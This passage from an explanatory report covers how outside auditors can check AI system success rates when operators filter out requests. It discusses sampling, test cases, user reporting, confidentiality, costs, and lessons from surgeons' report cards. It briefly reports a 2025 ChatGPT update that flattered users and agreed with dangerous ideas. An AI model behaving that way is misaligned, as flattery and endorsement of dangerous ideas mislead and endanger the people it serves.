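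The next step is to rerun a random sample of the excluded cases, which gives the estimate of 87% in the running example. The auditor should draw the sample, because an operator that knew which 400 requests the auditor would score could correct those records first or adjust the system to handle them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the equivalent rule for trials, which is to keep the list of random assignments from the people who enrol patients, because anyone who sees it may change who gets in.

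An auditor can't find unrecorded requests by reading the log, so the auditor should also submit unannounced test cases over several weeks, written like ordinary requests and sent from ordinary accounts. The auditor then checks whether each one appears in the log, whether it was accepted or refused according to the stated rule, and whether the operator recorded the right outcome. If 12 out of 200 test cases are missing from the log, the true share of missing requests is probably between 3% and 10%.

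Test cases take staff time, and some could do harm. For example, a pharmacy might dispense a real drug requested for an invented patient. The operator and auditor should agree in advance on which kinds of tests are allowed and how to cancel their effects, but not on the dates.

When a filter changes, the auditor should find out how much of any improvement comes from the filter. Suppose the operator received 10,000 similar requests in June, before it began sending low-confidence requests to staff. The system served 8,500 of them and got 7,800 right, or 91.8%. In July the rate rose to 95%. In June's log, 500 of the served requests fell below the confidence threshold the operator later adopted, and the system got 200 of those right. Without them, June's rate would also have been 95% (7,600 out of 8,000), so the filter explains the whole rise.

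This check works only if the log includes the confidence score for every request in June. If the operator changed the model at the same time, the auditor should run both versions on the same sample of requests, because the two versions' scores may not be comparable.

### Reports from people who were turned away

People whom a filter excludes may know things that the log doesn't contain, for example that they gave up halfway through a form, or misunderstood a refusal and never tried again. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by an AI system report their experiences to an administrator, who would look for patterns and act when enough reports pointed to the same problem. The administrator could be the operator, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body.

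In one example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A non-profit collects reports from applicants who believe the bank discriminated against them, along with details such as their race and finances. If financially healthy Black applicants report refusals at an unusually high rate, the non-profit can gather evidence for a legal case. The bank's repayment figures would not reveal this pattern, because they cover only people who received loans.

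Such reports can identify a problem without measuring how common it is. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, and many who were turned away won't know they can. An auditor can use the reports to decide where to look. If 40 people complain that the system refused requests in Portuguese, the auditor can score a larger random sample of Portuguese requests.

The public already does some of this on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with dangerous ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this worked because the problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A filter that wrongly excludes a small group of patients is unlikely to get the same attention. Dai and colleagues propose a public reporting system for AI and know of none like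 it in mainstream use.

### Access and independence

The people best able to check a success rate often have the most to gain from a high one. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. Their example is a study in which Waymo's own staff analyzed 7.14 million driverless miles. The company could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it had the mileage, which the public crash records don't contain, but it also had an interest in the result.

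As well as openness about data and methods, Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits, controlled access to records, and independent replication where possible.

Most of these remedies depend on dividing up work that operators now do alone. The operator can supply the logs and explain what the fields mean. Someone else should decide what counts as an offered case and as a success, draw the sample, and publish the result. The two sides should write down the method before either sees the outcomes, so neither can choose the definition that gives the better figure.

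An auditor who can only test the model can measure how well it answers the auditor's own questions, but cannot learn what users asked or how many requests the filter refused. A contract to audit a success rate should therefore give the auditor access to the request log, including refused requests, and the history of filter settings. It should also let the auditor publish counts from these records without the operator's approval.

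NHTSA has so far decided against independently verifying crash reports. It argues that checking would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it investigates serious cases anyway. Speed is a good reason to accept a first crash report unchecked, but an annual success rate can wait a month for an audit.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Totals for each filter rarely identify anyone, though an operator should merge categories that contain only a few people. The request log is more sensitive, because it may include medical details or private messages from people the system never served. An auditor can review the log on the operator's premises with names removed. The operator could also keep a random sample of refused requests instead of all of them, and delete it after the audit. As a precedent, NHTSA publishes crash data but withholds the last six characters of each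 vehicle's identification number and gives only the month of each crash.

Operators who consider their filters trade secrets can usually still publish what each filter is for and how many cases it removed, and show the exact settings only to the auditor. The exact rules of a fraud filter, for example, should stay private because criminals could use them to get past it, but knowing how many payments it blocked would help criminals very little.

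Broad confidentiality rights can let companies withhold facts that readers need. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Without knowing whether the car was inside that domain, outsiders can't tell whether the crash happened in conditions the company had said its car could handle. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details deserve protection but objects to hiding crash descriptions. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. It also questions why companies may remove road names, which other crash databases include.

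Counting takes little time for an operator that already keeps logs. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports, or about two hours per report. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report crashes of automated vehicles also spent two hours a month counting mileage, this would add about 1,600 hours, or 8%. The agency's latest revisions cut the burden by about 12,000 hours, so there seems to be room for this extra work. Companies with poor records would need longer at first.

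Audits take more work, mainly because people have to score the answers. Scoring 400 excluded requests at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. A small operator could score 50 in little more than a working day and still narrow the range for the full rate considerably. The work is much harder to justify for a film recommender than for a system that renews prescriptions.

### Surgeons' report cards

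Publishing success rates could encourage more filtering, because an operator that competes on its served rate can raise it by turning away hard requests. Economists have studied a similar temptation among heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began publishing death rates after bypass surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used records from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, to compare older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients, relative to other states, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were avoiding sicker ones. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker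 patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other studies are less discouraging. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found no sign that older patients in New York had lost access to surgery, and deaths after bypass operations fell faster there than nationally. *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) studied a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries. In states that published results, 37.7% of older heart attack patients had the procedure, compared with 42.7% in other states, but overall death rates among heart attack patients were about the same. Publishing results therefore seems able to change whom doctors treat without always leaving patients worse off.

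The usual response to this problem is risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those expected for similar patients. Suppose 4% of one surgeon's patients die when 6% would be expected to, given their age and illnesses, and 2% of another's die when 1.5% would be expected to. The first surgeon did better than expected and the second did worse, even though the first has twice the death rate. An operator could similarly compare its success rate with the rate expected for its mix of routine and complex requests, so that accepting hard requests would not count against it.

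Risk adjustment can account only for difficulty that the records capture. New York was already adjusting its figures when Dranove and colleagues found signs of selection there. A surgeon who examines a patient may notice frailty that isn't in the records, and can then improve an adjusted score by declining to operate. Staff who read a request before passing it to an AI system may likewise notice difficulties that an analyst can't see in the records.

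Judging operators on a figure that filtering can't improve protects better against this. Dranove and colleagues did something like it by also following patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A hospital couldn't make this group look healthier by refusing to operate on some of them.

The full rate serves the same purpose for an AI system. Suppose the operator in the running example turns away another 500 requests, 350 of which the system would have handled correctly.

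| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Served rate | 95% | 96.7% |
| Coverage | 80% | 75% |
| Lowest possible full rate | 76% | 72.5% |
| Full rate | 87% | 87% |

A buyer who looks only at the served rate will reward the operator for the change. A buyer who looks at the full rate will see no improvement, and one who relies on the lowest possible rate will see a decline. The operator could still try to raise its full rate by arguing that the 500 requests should not count as offered cases, so buyers should write the definition of an offered case into the contract before the service starts.
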